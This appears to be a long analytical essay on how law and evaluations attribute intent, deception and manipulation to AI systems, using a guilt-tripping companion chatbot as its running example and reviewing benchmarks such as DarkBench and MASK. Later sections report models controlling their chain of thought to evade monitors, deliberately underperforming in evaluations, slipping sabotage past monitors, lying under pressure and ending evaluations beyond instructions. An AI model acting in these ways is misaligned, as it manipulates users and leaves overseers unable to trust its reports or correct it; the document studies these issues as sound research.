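The chatbot intends the guilt because guilt is its means of keeping people talking. If a user already felt guilty about leaving, she would stay after a plain goodbye too, and the chatbot's line would be unnecessary. Ward and colleagues give the example of a coffee-fetching robot that intends to get the beans and run the machine, because it could skip either step if someone else had already done it. AI safety researchers call such steps instrumental goals.

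By contrast, the chatbot doesn't intend the user's distress afterwards. If she were certain to lie awake feeling wretched whatever it did, it would have as much reason as before to use guilt, because a plain goodbye would still end the session after 20 minutes. The same reasoning applies to the serious harm to 400 people.

The result for guilt depends on why people stay. If they stay because the line makes them curious, sessions with a plain goodbye would still last 20 minutes even if users were guaranteed to feel guilty, so the guilt would also be a side effect. An assessor could not tell why people stay from session lengths alone.

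The chatbot also intends the longer session only for users whom the line influences. Ward and colleagues imagine a recommender system that gets credit for the time people spend watching, and a user who falls asleep with the app still running. The recommender gets credit for that time but did not intend it, because it could do nothing to affect it. Similarly, if a user would have stayed for another six minutes anyway, the chatbot didn't intentionally keep her.

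### Side effects and foreseeability

A rule that relied only on this test would miss the worst result in the goodbye example. The 400 people came to serious harm because the chatbot kept them talking, but their harm did not raise its score. A foreseeability test covers such harm because it applies whether or not the harm was useful to anyone.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also separate blame from intention. Their degree of blameworthiness starts with how much more likely an action made a bad outcome than an alternative would have. They then reduce it if the alternative required a sacrifice, so a person who refuses to die to save someone else gets little blame. For one user of the companion app, the guilt raises the chance of serious harm by one in 5,000. The developer would lose only a few minutes of use with a plain goodbye, so the blame is barely reduced. The degree of blame for harm to any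 one user is about 0.0002 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the developer made the same choice for 2 million people.

The calculation can use probabilities other than those the agent actually believed. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a doctor who prescribes a drug that kills a patient with a heart condition. He honestly thought it was safe, but only because he was too lazy to read the warnings. They would judge him by the probabilities he should have had, so this part of their theory works like an objective standard. A developer that never read its chatbot's farewells is in much the same position as the doctor.

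Ashton, one of the four researchers behind the factors above, would still count some side effects as intended. In a 2022 article he set out requirements for a definition of intent that lawyers could apply to algorithms. As Ward and colleagues summarise them, a result that the agent wants can be intended even if it is very unlikely, since otherwise people could attempt long-shot crimes with impunity. A side effect that the agent doesn't want can be indirectly intended if it is almost certain. Someone who blows up a plane in flight to collect the insurance on it indirectly intends the passengers' deaths, even if he doesn't want them to die.

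On Ashton's approach, the chatbot might indirectly intend a user's bad night if the line nearly always causes one. It would not indirectly intend her serious illness, which has a probability of 0.02%. Such an illness is almost certain among 2 million users, but the chatbot writes each reply to one person, while the developer decides what all of them will receive. Ashton also requires the agent itself to foresee the result. A chatbot trained on session length probably does not foresee what happens to people months later, whereas the developer can at least read the research.

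### Inferring goals from changes in behaviour

The worked example assumed that the chatbot pursues session length because training rewarded it, but a system can learn a different aim from the one its training rewarded. CoinRun is a video game in which a character avoids obstacles to collect a coin, which is normally at the right-hand end of the level. Researchers trained a program to play it by rewarding it for collecting the coin. When they then placed the coin directly in front of the character, the program ignored it and ran to the end of the level, because it had learned to go right.

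Ward and colleagues use this experiment to illustrate a second version of their test, which doesn't require knowing the system's goal. The tester fixes an outcome and checks whether the system changes its behaviour. The program kept running after it was given the coin, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. Another program, trained on levels with coins in many places, went for a coin in front of it and no longer headed for the end, so by this test it intended to get the coin.

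Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, a language model released in 2023. When a user with symptoms of a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, it told him to call for help and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. They take this as evidence that the first reply was intended to get him medical attention. In another conversation, they instructed the model to make the user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit until he said the word, and kept hinting if he said "apple" instead. These few conversations with a model that is now old show how one might apply the test, but not how often current models have particular aims.

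A tester could examine the companion chatbot in the same way. In some conversations she would only say goodnight, and in others she would say goodnight but promise to stay for another six minutes. If the appeals to guilt mostly disappeared after the promise, that would be evidence that the chatbot uses them to keep people talking. If they continued at the same rate, the chatbot might simply have a habit of responding to goodnight that way.

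The test would miss such a habit, even though training had reinforced the guilt-tripping because it kept people talking. The farewells would therefore satisfy the causal condition that Pepp and colleagues propose for manipulation, and users would feel just as guilty. A regulator that required evidence of adjustment before finding manipulation would clear the developer because its model kept using guilt when it was no longer needed.

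Very simple systems can also pass the test. A thermostat would, because it stops heating once the room is warm. Ward and colleagues accept that their behavioural definition covers a very broad range of systems, and think it fits better the more a system resembles a rational agent. They prove that it matches the goal-based version if the system always chooses the best response to any change in its environment, and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so. They argue that GPT-4 comes close enough for the test to be informative, but admit that it is unclear how far language models meet these conditions.

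### How modelling choices change the result

Two assessors can apply the counterfactual test correctly and still disagree if they describe the situation differently. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show this with a version of the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is heading for five people, and someone can divert it onto a loop of track, where it will hit and kill a man and stop before it reaches the five. An assessor who treats the collision and the man's death as separate events will conclude that the person diverting the trolley intends to hit him but not to kill him, because the collision alone would stop the trolley. An assessor who treats them as one event will conclude that the person intends his death.

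The same choice arises with the goodbyes. I considered the user's guilt separately from her distress after logging off, and found that only the guilt was intended.

The developer's lawyer would want to treat guilt at bedtime and misery an hour later as separate, while a regulator could argue that they are one continuous experience. The test does not determine which description a court should use.

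The result also depends on which alternative the action is compared with. Suppose a joke would also have kept the user talking for 26 minutes. The guilt-inducing line then had no advantage over the joke, even before anything was guaranteed. The smallest set of outcomes that satisfies the condition is therefore empty, so the chatbot intended nothing by choosing guilt. That result is absurd, and a company could reach it just by finding an equally effective joke. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner recommend comparing an action with a natural default, such as doing nothing, or with what society would regard as the right thing to do. When a user says goodnight to a chatbot, a plain goodbye seems to fit both.

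A tester can also change more than she meant to. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, and it did. When the user added that he already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Naming the explosive may have made the model recognise what the instructions were for, or give more weight to avoiding harm. The refusal therefore doesn't establish that GPT-4 had intended to teach him, as a naive reading of the test would imply. The tester with the companion chatbot faces a similar problem, because a user who promises to stay may also seem friendlier. She could reduce it by wording the promise in many different ways.

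### Deception without intent

Most definitions of deception require an intention to make someone believe something false. Franklin and colleagues keep that requirement, using their behavioural notion of intent, and add that the system must aim to distort people's understanding or behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. But Ward and colleagues mention a study of lying by language models that left intention out because it "is not clearly defined for LLMs".

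In *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021), Zachary Kenton and colleagues instead borrowed a functional definition of deception from the study of animal signals. A signaller deceives a receiver if the receiver's response to a signal benefits the signaller and would be appropriate if the signal meant that some condition held, but the condition doesn't hold. Biologists can apply this definition to a harmless fly that looks like a wasp without asking what the fly intends. In the goodbye example, the user stays because the chatbot seems lonely, which would be a kind response if it were. It is harder to say how the chatbot benefits, but one possible answer is that longer sessions raised its score in training.

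In *Truthful AI* (2021), Owain Evans and colleagues propose a standard closer to negligence, under which AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system should have been able to recognise this. The standard covers a companion chatbot's "I'll just sit here by myself, then" only if that line counts as a statement. If it does, a current language model should be able to recognise that it is false, since most will say, if asked, that they don't sit anywhere between conversations. The developer could reply that users of a companion app have chosen a kind of fiction. A chatbot could also mislead people while meeting the standard, for example by telling a user only true things about how many people feel lonely at night.

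In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney judges statements by their effect on the listener. He calls a statement deceptive if it leads people away from the beliefs they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, and manipulative if it leads them away from the choices they would endorse under those conditions. The conditions are, roughly, having the relevant information and enough time to think. A user who knew why the chatbot had learned its line, and who thought about it for a while, would probably go to bed. The line is therefore manipulative on Tarsney's account, even if she never believed the program was lonely.

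The accounts disagree about honest mistakes. If a chatbot gives the wrong date for a battle, it gains nothing, so Kenton and colleagues would not call it deceptive. Evans and colleagues would object only if the system should have been able to recognise the error. Tarsney's definition seems to cover any false date that a user believes, which is much broader than the ordinary meaning of "deceptive". He defends holding AI systems to stricter standards than people, which is reasonable if the consequence is a correction or a label but would be harsh if it were a fine.

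His account also requires someone to judge what users would choose after reflection. That is easy when a user has said she wants to sleep, but much harder when the user is a lonely man who enjoys the extra six minutes and would defend them the next morning.

### Legal proposals to attribute intent to AI systems

Some lawyers would let courts treat a system's conduct as intentional without settling what intention is. Gervais and Nay propose five factors for courts to weigh. The first two, which concern behaviour, are whether the system chooses its own means without human control and whether it keeps pursuing an objective despite obstacles. The others are whether its design leads people to trust it or become attached to it, how hard its behaviour is to explain, and how risky the setting is. A court would need less evidence to find intent in a chatbot for children than in one that summarises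 invoices.

Gervais and Nay support persistence as a factor with an experiment in which AI agents faced a series of failures. In 50 trials, no agent drifted from its objective, even when it gave up on the task. Some switched programming languages or wrote cryptographic code by hand, though nobody had suggested it. This is good evidence that agents find their own means, but it is less relevant to the goodbyes, where the problem is an aim that nobody asked for.

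Under the five factors, a court could quite easily treat the guilt-inducing goodbyes as intentional. Nobody wrote the line, the app encourages attachment, and many of its users are lonely. The court would need the transcripts to judge persistence. A chatbot that tries guilt once is less persistent than one that asks the user what she will dream about when she says goodnight again.

Only the first two factors are evidence of an aim, though. Opacity is an odd sign of intention, since a system doesn't become more purposeful because its makers can't explain it. It makes more sense as a rule of evidence, and Gervais and Nay suggest that courts might draw conclusions against a company that controls a system but can't explain what it did. They say the factors justify attributing intent for a particular legal purpose but don't establish that it exists, so the same conduct might count as intentional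 in a civil claim but not in a criminal trial.

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose that AI agents should have legal duties of their own. They focus mainly on future agents that can do anything a human expert can do on a computer, and they want developers to be legally required to design such agents to obey the law. Many laws refer to mental states, so they have to explain how an agent could break such laws. They regard an intention as largely a disposition to do what furthers some end and avoid what frustrates it, which a program could have without feeling anything. But they think it is more useful to ask which way of inferring or imputing mental states would best protect people.

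O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that an AI system "knows" whatever information someone has entered into it. If a widower has told a companion chatbot that he is thinking about suicide, the chatbot would know this when it tries to keep him from leaving, although no employee does. Evidence of intent could include a model's instructions and training methods, its written reasoning, which evaluators also examine, and interpretability research, which tries to work out what the model's internal calculations represent. O'Keefe and colleagues would probably let judges and juries consider all of this together, as some scholars recommend for corporations.

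They also suggest that a legislature could avoid the question by creating parallel offences for AI agents that don't require a mental state. For example, it is a crime under the Model Penal Code to make a false or misleading written statement to obtain property. An AI agent would commit the parallel offence if it made such a statement and a reasonable person with the same information and cognitive abilities would have expected the harmful result.

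This is in effect an objective standard, and it suits the goodbyes fairly well. A reasonable person who wrote the line to a lonely user would expect her to feel guilty and stay. However, judging an agent by its own abilities would set a lower standard for less capable models, and a company shouldn't be able to reduce its responsibilities by giving vulnerable people a cheaper chatbot.

### Whether attributing intent shields companies

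Critics of this approach fear that if courts say a chatbot intended something, the company will deny having intended it itself. O'Keefe and colleagues cite the concern that describing AI systems as agents hides the human decisions behind them. They reply that recognising an AI agent as a new kind of actor makes its developers' responsibility clearer, because the developers create and direct that actor. If the agent had no duties, companies could replace employees who must obey the law with software that need not.

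Like the critics, Gervais and Nay worry that legal personhood could shift blame away from people who still have meaningful control. They also reject proposals to hold AI systems criminally liable, because a program cannot be deterred or shamed and its developer or deployer would end up paying anyway. They would treat the system's conduct as the company's, much as an employer answers for an employee. Criminal law would focus on people who knowingly expose others to a substantial and unjustifiable danger by releasing a system.

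The comparison with employees gives companies one possible defence, because employers are generally not responsible for what an employee does entirely for his own purposes. A company could argue that its chatbot had developed an aim that nobody gave it and was no longer doing the company's work. The argument would fail for the goodbyes, because the developer wanted longer sessions. It might have more success if a chatbot learned to turn users against their families and the company gained nothing from it.

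Gervais and Nay also compare AI systems to animals, which raises doubt about whether courts need to attribute intent at all. The owner of a dog known to be dangerous must pay when it bites someone, and the court doesn't have to decide what the dog intended. They point out that AI systems, unlike animals, have objectives that people designed, but this seems to be a reason to examine the designers' conduct. If negligence or product liability already covers the harm, finding that the chatbot meant to cause guilt adds little and gives experts another question to dispute.

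Attributing intent to an AI system could still be useful where a statute requires intent and offers no alternative, or where a court has to decide how serious a violation was. Even then, the statute may require intent from the company rather than the system. Texas prohibits developing or deploying a system in a manner that intentionally aims at certain harms, so proof of a chatbot's aims would help only if a court also attributed them to the company. Legislators who allow courts to do this could let a system's aims count as evidence against a company but never as a defence. California has already adopted the limit on defences by barring defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.

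## Model evaluations that score the system's conduct

Most evaluators who test models before release score what a model writes, and they seldom try to work out what it is aiming at. To test the companion chatbot in the goodbye example, an evaluator would write a few hundred messages in which users say they are leaving, and collect the replies. A judge, who may be a person or another language model, would then mark each reply that uses a technique on the evaluator's list, such as guilt or pretended feelings. The evaluator would report the share of replies marked.

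This procedure does not require a finding about what anyone intended, because the reply itself counts as the wrong. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) call this wrong "process harm", meaning the harm of bypassing someone's reasoning, whether or not the attempt succeeds. "Outcome harm" is the damage that follows if it does. Evaluators cannot study outcomes before release, but they can measure a model's propensity, which is how often it uses manipulative techniques. The result depends on the prompts, so the companion chatbot, which manipulates users when they say goodbye, would score zero on a test that includes no goodbyes.

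### DarkBench

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models, all now old, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Mistral for six dark patterns. The researchers wrote sample prompts for each pattern by hand, had language models generate more, and reviewed the results, ending up with 660 prompts. For "sneaking", for example, a user asks the model to correct the grammar of an opinion, and the judge checks whether the opinion has changed. For "user retention", someone who has had a terrible day asks the model to be a friend.

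Each model answered every prompt once, for a total of 9,240 conversations. Three language models then judged each conversation for the pattern its prompt was meant to elicit. Three people also marked 1,680 conversations so that Kran and colleagues could compare the judges' answers with theirs. The last column below gives the range of Cohen's kappa across the three judges. Kappa measures agreement, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

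| Pattern | What the judge looks for | GPT-4o's rate | Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate | Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate | Kappa with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | A rewrite or summary that changes the user's meaning | 79% | 66% | 49% | 0.42–0.56 |
| User retention | An attempt to foster friendship | 77% | 73% | 49% | 0.62–0.72 |
| Harmful generation | Harmful or dangerous content | 55% | 50% | 56% | 0.90–0.98 |
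| Anthropomorphisation | A suggestion that the chatbot is a person | 35% | 40% | 18% | 0.64–0.75 |
| Brand bias | Favouring the chatbot's own maker | 29% | 19% | 15% | 0.44–0.49 |
| Sycophancy | Untruths that reinforce the user's beliefs | 13% | 8% | 4% | 0.27–0.73 |
| All six | | 48% | 43% | 32% | 0.70–0.75 |

Kran and colleagues' headline rate of 48% on DarkBench comes from GPT-4o, the strictest judge. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet judges the same conversations, the rate is 32%. The ranking of the models depends less on the judge. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest average under all three judges, and GPT-3.5 Turbo had the highest or tied for it. DarkBench is therefore better evidence of which models are worse than of how often they manipulate people.

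The judges agreed with people on 86% to 89% of marks overall, but these rates overstate how reliable the judges were. Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with people about sycophancy 89% of the time, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of only 0.27. Sycophancy was rare, so a judge could agree with people most of the time by always marking it absent.

Kran and colleagues also write that some models are "explicitly designed to favor their developers' products", but their method can't establish this. GPT-4 showed brand bias in 64% of the relevant conversations, as scored by GPT-4o, but it might have learned this bias from the many web pages that discuss OpenAI's products.

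DarkBench would probably miss the guilt-inducing goodbyes. Kran and colleagues left the closest established dark pattern, "confirmshaming" (wording that makes people ashamed to decline something), out of the benchmark, partly because they thought chatbots rarely use that kind of emotional manipulation. De Freitas and colleagues' audit of companion apps suggests that some chatbots use it quite often. Kran and colleagues also could not systematically test chatbots that run on a company's private system prompt, as most companion apps presumably do.

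### Conversations with simulated users

A reply that looks harmless on its own may be part of a harmful pattern. For example, a chatbot that asks a user to stay once is friendly, but asking five times in a row no longer is. Evaluators can capture such patterns by having a second language model play the user and keep the conversation going.

For *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) drew 809 measures of behaviour from 26 benchmarks. They built three scenarios for each measure, each with a teenage and an adult version, and ran them all with ten models, producing 48,540 six-turn conversations. The simulated user has a persona, a reason for seeking help and a hidden instruction to bring about a failure. She must also make particular moves at set turns. In one example, a learner wants the model to choose between two courses for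 her, and at the third turn she stresses that the enrolment deadline is close. The simulator chooses the wording in response to what the model has said.

A judge model decides whether the behaviour occurred. Of the 809 measures, 460 test for good behaviour, such as encouraging users to see other people, and 349 test for bad behaviour, such as encouraging excessive engagement. The models showed the good behaviour in 68.7% of evaluations and avoided the bad behaviour in only 53.1%. The simulated users were trying to make the models fail, so the second figure doesn't show how often ordinary conversations are harmful. When human experts reviewed a sample, their majority verdict matched the judge's in 83.3% of cases, with a kappa of 0.667.

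Simulation lets evaluators test situations that they could not ethically create with real people, such as a suicidal teenager asking a chatbot for company. But a simulated user is not lonely and cannot lose sleep by staying up to talk. If the simulated user stays for another six minutes, that shows only that a language model predicted a user might stay. A six-turn conversation is also much shorter than the months of nightly conversations through which a companion app would make someone dependent.

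Akbulut and colleagues add that an attempt at manipulation succeeds only if a person changes her mind, so a test without people can't measure success. The experiment in *AI Watchdog* (2026) did involve people. GPT-4o used dark patterns in live chats with participants, who then made a choice that showed whether the steering had worked.

### Marking the goodbye reply

The wording of the rubric, the judge's scoring instructions, can matter as much as the choice of judge. Suppose the companion app's first screen tells users that the chatbot is a program without feelings, and two evaluators then score the chatbot's farewells.

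The first rater uses a falsehood rubric and marks a reply if it would leave a reasonable user of this app with a false belief about the chatbot. The second rater uses a pressure rubric and marks a reply if it makes a user feel bad about doing what she has just said she will do.

| Reply to "I'm off to bed, goodnight" | Falsehood rubric | Pressure rubric |
|---|---|---|
| "Goodnight, sleep well." | Pass | Pass |
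| "Goodnight! I reread your story this afternoon and loved it." | Marked | Pass |
| "I'll just sit here by myself, then." | Pass | Marked |

The first evaluator passes the guilt-inducing line because users know the chatbot is a program and will take its loneliness as part of the character. She flags the compliment about the story because a user could easily believe the app had processed the story again that afternoon, which it had not. The second evaluator flags the guilt-inducing line but passes the compliment, since it puts no pressure on anyone.

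Suppose that in a sample of 300 chatbot farewells, 100 use guilt, 60 contain an invented compliment and 140 are plain. The chatbot scores 33% on the pressure rubric and 20% on the falsehood rubric. If the developer replaces every farewell that uses guilt with a plain goodnight, the pressure score falls to zero but the falsehood score doesn't change, so a company that reported only the falsehood score would appear to have made no improvement.

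Neither evaluator has made a mistake. The falsehood rubric is close to the FTC's test for deception, and the pressure rubric is closer to undue influence in EU law or California's concern with impaired choice. An evaluator should choose the rubric that fits the rule the score will help enforce, and publish the rubric's wording with the score.

### Separating lies from errors

Some evaluators try to infer part of the model's mental state. A false statement from a model may be a lie or a mistake, and a judge who sees only the statement can't tell which. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separates the two by comparing the statement with what the model says when it has no reason to lie.

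The researchers define lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief, with the intent that someone accept the statement as true. Each of their 1,500 examples concerns a fact that they can check, such as the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4%. For each fact, a pressure prompt places the model in a situation where a falsehood would be useful, such as writing a press statement. Neutral prompts ask for the same fact three times without that pressure, and for yes-or-no facts the researchers add two indirect questions. If the model's answers to these unpressured questions are inconsistent, they conclude that it has no belief on the matter and don't count a lie.

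A judge model extracts the answer from each reply, and a program compares the answers. If a model answers 11.4% when asked neutrally but writes 8% in a press statement, that counts as a lie. A model that gives 8% both times is wrong but honest.

Ten leading models of early 2025 lied on between 27% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 63% (Grok 2) of examples. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate but tended to lie more often, so a developer could not cite its model's better factual knowledge as evidence of honesty. The researchers also labelled 150 examples by hand, and their labels matched the automated ones 86.4% of the time.

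Ren and colleagues use the neutral answers in place of evidence that the model knew its statement was false. They do not test the other half of the definition, the intent to mislead. They write that it is "built into the fabric of the examples", because the press statement is meant to be believed.

That assumption is weaker for some examples than for others. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the benchmark's six kinds of pressure, one of which is a user asking the model for disinformation. A model that complies has written something it "believes" to be false, but the user isn't deceived, and the plan to mislead others is the user's own. It may still be sensible to hold the model's developer responsible, though for helping with a deception rather than committing one.

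Ren and colleagues also asked GPT-4o afterwards, with the pressure removed, whether it had lied. Its answers matched their labels in 83.6% of cases. This gives the method some support, but the model's admission is also model output, and could be wrong about the earlier reply for the same reasons any other output could be wrong.

Like the standard in *Truthful AI*, the method applies to the goodbye line only if it counts as a statement. The method also covers only explicit falsehoods, so a chatbot that made users feel guilty with true statements or omissions would pass.

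### Reasoning traces as evidence of intent

Many current models write out reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If the companion chatbot wrote "she will stay if I sound lonely" before its reply, an assessor would have something close to direct evidence of manipulative intent. The therapy chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained wrote reasoning of this kind, though that reasoning may not have produced their replies.

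Companies also rely on models' chains of thought to watch for misbehaviour. For OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), researchers simulated the model's use on more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks and read its chain of thought to decide whether its conduct was misaligned. In 2025, several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a paper that called chains of thought a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*.

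On 3 September 2026, the day it released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that this evidence had become weaker. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection, and it sometimes got sabotage past the company's monitors. Forkast, a news site, reports that Astra scored 60.9% for controlling its chain of thought, up from 16.1% for Sol.

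OpenAI qualified the finding, writing that it had seen no evidence that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text and that the results came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring. But the system card, as quoted in the LessWrong post *Astra Is Hard To Monitor*, also reports a decrease in the standard tests, where nobody encouraged evasion. The card describes this decrease as "substantial", according to The Stack.

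In OpenAI's simulated coding tasks, Astra received about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. Astra may well have behaved better, but the reviewers judged it by its chain of thought, and a model that writes down less incriminating reasoning would receive fewer flags even if its behaviour had not changed. Tests that record only actions don't have this weakness. In one, OpenAI planted a forbidden shortcut among extremely hard hacking problems. Sol mounted a substantial attack on it in 55.4% of cases, and Astra never did.

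A plan to deceive written in a model's trace still counts against the model, though evaluators should allow for the possibility that the text didn't drive the reply. The absence of a plan now doesn't prove much. This imbalance may get worse, because OpenAI's Astra reportedly uses looped Transformers, a design in which a model runs its calculations through the same layers repeatedly before it writes anything. Experts who spoke to Fortune for *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies extending the technique until nobody can follow a model's reasoning.

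Interpretability research offers another source of evidence. *Section 4a*, an online summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes episodes in which the model went far beyond its instructions. In one, someone asked it to end a single evaluation and it ended everyone's. Internal features that researchers link to concealment and strategic manipulation were active during these episodes. The summary concludes that the model was aware it was being deceptive, but the evidence does not establish this. Researchers label a feature by interpreting when it tends to be active, and a feature linked to concealment might also be active when a model merely represents the idea of hiding something. Anthropic was "fairly confident" that the model was trying to complete its users' tasks by unwanted means and had no hidden goals.

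### Intent in laboratories' definitions and scores

Laboratories often define manipulation or deception in terms of intent but score it without assessing intent. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who describe the method behind the manipulation results for Gemini 3 Pro, define manipulation as "deliberately circumventing or depreciating" a person's capacity to reason. They measure a model's propensity to manipulate by the frequency of manipulative cues in its messages. A judge can count these cues without knowing whether any were deliberate.

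In one condition, the experimenters give the model a covert goal and tell it to use manipulative cues. In another, they give it the same goal but tell it not to deceive anyone. Neither condition matches the goodbye example, where nobody gave the chatbot a covert goal and the manipulation came from training.

OpenAI scores deception in Astra without mentioning intent in the test. In coding tasks, its evaluators count final replies that misrepresent what the model did, such as claiming it ran a check when it hadn't. In a simpler test, they disable the search tool and count the replies in which the model doesn't say so. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol's failure rate was about four times Astra's on the coding tasks and about ten times Astra's on the search test. Both tests would count honest mistakes as well as lies, which seems right for a user who needs to know whether the check was done.

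OpenAI also tests for emotional reliance, using simulated users who try to draw the model into violating the company's policies. The score is the share of the model's messages that comply, which can hide an isolated violation. For example, a companion chatbot that writes 49 acceptable messages and one guilt-inducing farewell would score 98%.

In its assessment of Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic measures sycophancy separately from hallucination and reports that the model improved markedly on both since Sonnet 4.6. Neither label refers to an intention, although "sycophancy" suggests a purpose for the behaviour.

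| Evaluation | Intent in the definition | What the evaluators score |
|---|---|---|
| DarkBench | Only the user's, which the pattern works against | A judge's mark on one reply |
| MASK | Yes, an intent that someone believe the statement | Conflict between pressured and neutral answers |
| Google DeepMind's propensity measure | Yes, "deliberately" | Manipulative cues in the model's messages |
| OpenAI's coding deception test | No | Misleading claims in the final reply |
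| OpenAI's simulated coding tasks | Not required, but the reasoning is the evidence | Flags from reading the chain of thought |

A court should treat a "deception rate" in a system card as evidence of what the developer could foresee, or of what it knew once it had the results, rather than as a count of intentional deceptions.

### Where conduct scores mislead

Judges may mark kindness as manipulation. In one of DarkBench's sample replies, Claude 3 Opus thanks a user who wants to talk every day, says it enjoys nice conversations, and explains that as an AI it can't commit to daily talks. Kran and colleagues contrast this with a reply from Llama 3 70B, which happily agrees. Yet in the user retention category, GPT-4o flagged 84% of Claude 3 Opus's conversations. The prompts come from people asking for comfort, and almost any comforting answer fosters some sense of friendship. Archiwaranguprok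 and colleagues partly avoid this problem by also rewarding good behaviour, so a model can't get a perfect score by being cold.

When the behaviour is rare, even a judge with small error rates can badly distort the measured rate. Suppose a developer has reduced guilt-inducing lines to 100 in 10,000 farewells. A judge that catches 90% of them and wrongly marks 5% of the harmless replies will mark 585 farewells, only 90 of which are guilt-inducing. The reported rate is then nearly 6%, when the true rate is 1%. A regulator would want people to read the marked replies before fining anyone.

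Reading the transcripts also helps catch blind spots that judges share with the models they score. Kran and colleagues found signs that Gemini 1.5 Pro was relatively lenient about brand bias in Gemini models. The LessWrong post *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* objects that Anthropic's evaluators came largely from the same model family as the model under test, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. Using several judges from one family would not solve this problem, because if they all learned from similar text that a sulky farewell is charming, they will all pass it.

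A score also loses value as evidence once developers train on the test. Kran and colleagues recommend using DarkBench to train dark patterns out of models. This may improve the models, but the developer could then no longer cite its DarkBench score as independent proof. The companion chatbot might stop saying that it will be alone and learn to say "But you haven't heard the best part yet", which keeps people talking just as well but contains no guilt-tripping for a judge to mark. Training can also overshoot. Anthropic qualified its favourable findings on Sonnet 5's sycophancy with a remark about "wet blanket" responses.

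Evaluators can guard against models adapting to a test by keeping some of it secret. Ren and colleagues held back 500 of their examples to see whether models had adapted to the public ones. OpenAI built two of its tests of whether Astra respects restrictions only after it finished training the model.

Models may also behave better because they recognise that they are being tested. Ren and colleagues avoided names such as "ABC Company" and "John Doe" in their prompts because these could reveal that nothing was at stake. OpenAI looks for "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. But OpenAI counts only cases that appear in the chain of thought, so a model with a less revealing chain of thought could seem less aware of tests than it is. The critique of Anthropic's system card argues that the company underestimated how often Claude Opus 4.8 knew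 it was being tested.

A developer can check its farewell tests fairly simply after release by comparing them with a sample of real farewells, collected with users' consent. If the system uses guilt in a third of the real farewells and in almost none of the test ones, the test score was wrong, whatever the reason. The developer would learn this only after users had received the replies.

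## Experiments that measure the effect on people

To learn whether a model's guilt trips make anyone stay up late, researchers have to let people talk to the model and compare them with people who did something else, or study conversations that users have already had. The share of replies that contain a guilt trip doesn't measure this effect.

### Process harm and outcome harm

El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, argued that evaluators should look for process harm, which comes from the manipulation itself, as well as outcome harm, which comes from its results. Suppose a user of the companion chatbot in the goodbye example reads "I'll just sit here by myself, then", ignores it and goes to bed. She has suffered only process harm. If she stays because of the message, sleeps badly and fails an exam the next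 day, she has suffered both. If she stays up because the chatbot tells good stories, she may fail the same exam, but the failure is not a harm of manipulation because the chatbot hasn't bypassed her reasoning.

Akbulut and colleagues measure process harm by propensity, the share of a model's replies that contain at least one of eight manipulative cues. The cues are appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning outsiders, false promises, false urgency, pressure to conform, and attempts to make people doubt either their surroundings or their own perception. They measure outcome harm by efficacy, which is how much more often people change their beliefs or actions after talking to the model than after a comparison activity.

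Efficacy is only a rough proxy for outcome harm. The researchers' definition of outcome harm requires a change that is bad for the person, but their measure also counts changes that harm no one. They call the measure "persuasive efficacy" because honest arguments may have produced some of the change.

The researchers measure process partly because a model's behaviour before release might predict its later effects on people, but their results cast doubt on whether it does.

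### Google DeepMind's nine experiments

In March 2026 Akbulut and colleagues reported nine experiments on Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants. In each of the United Kingdom, the United States and India, they ran one experiment on public policy, one on finance and one on health. Participants first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read cards that favoured one side. The others talked to Gemini for at least five exchanges while it argued for one side. The researchers either told Gemini to use manipulative cues (explicit steering) or gave it only a covert goal and an instruction not to deceive (non-explicit steering).

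Participants then gave their opinion again and made a decision about their own money. In the policy experiments, they could donate part of a bonus of about £3 to a campaign group. In the finance experiments, they divided an imaginary £1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one, then chose whether to stake a further £1 bonus on their strategy. In the health experiments, they chose between two food supplements and could give up part of their bonus for a trial. The campaign groups, funds and supplements did not exist, and everyone was debriefed at the end.

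The table shows the share of participants in each group who changed their view in the intended direction or committed money. A view counts as "strengthened" if it moved at least half of the way from its starting point to the end of the scale the participant already favoured, and as "reversed" if it crossed the midpoint. The figures in brackets are odds ratios relative to the cards.

| Outcome | Cards | Gemini with a goal only | Gemini with orders to manipulate |
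|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: view strengthened | 47% | 55% (1.39) | 56% (1.46) |
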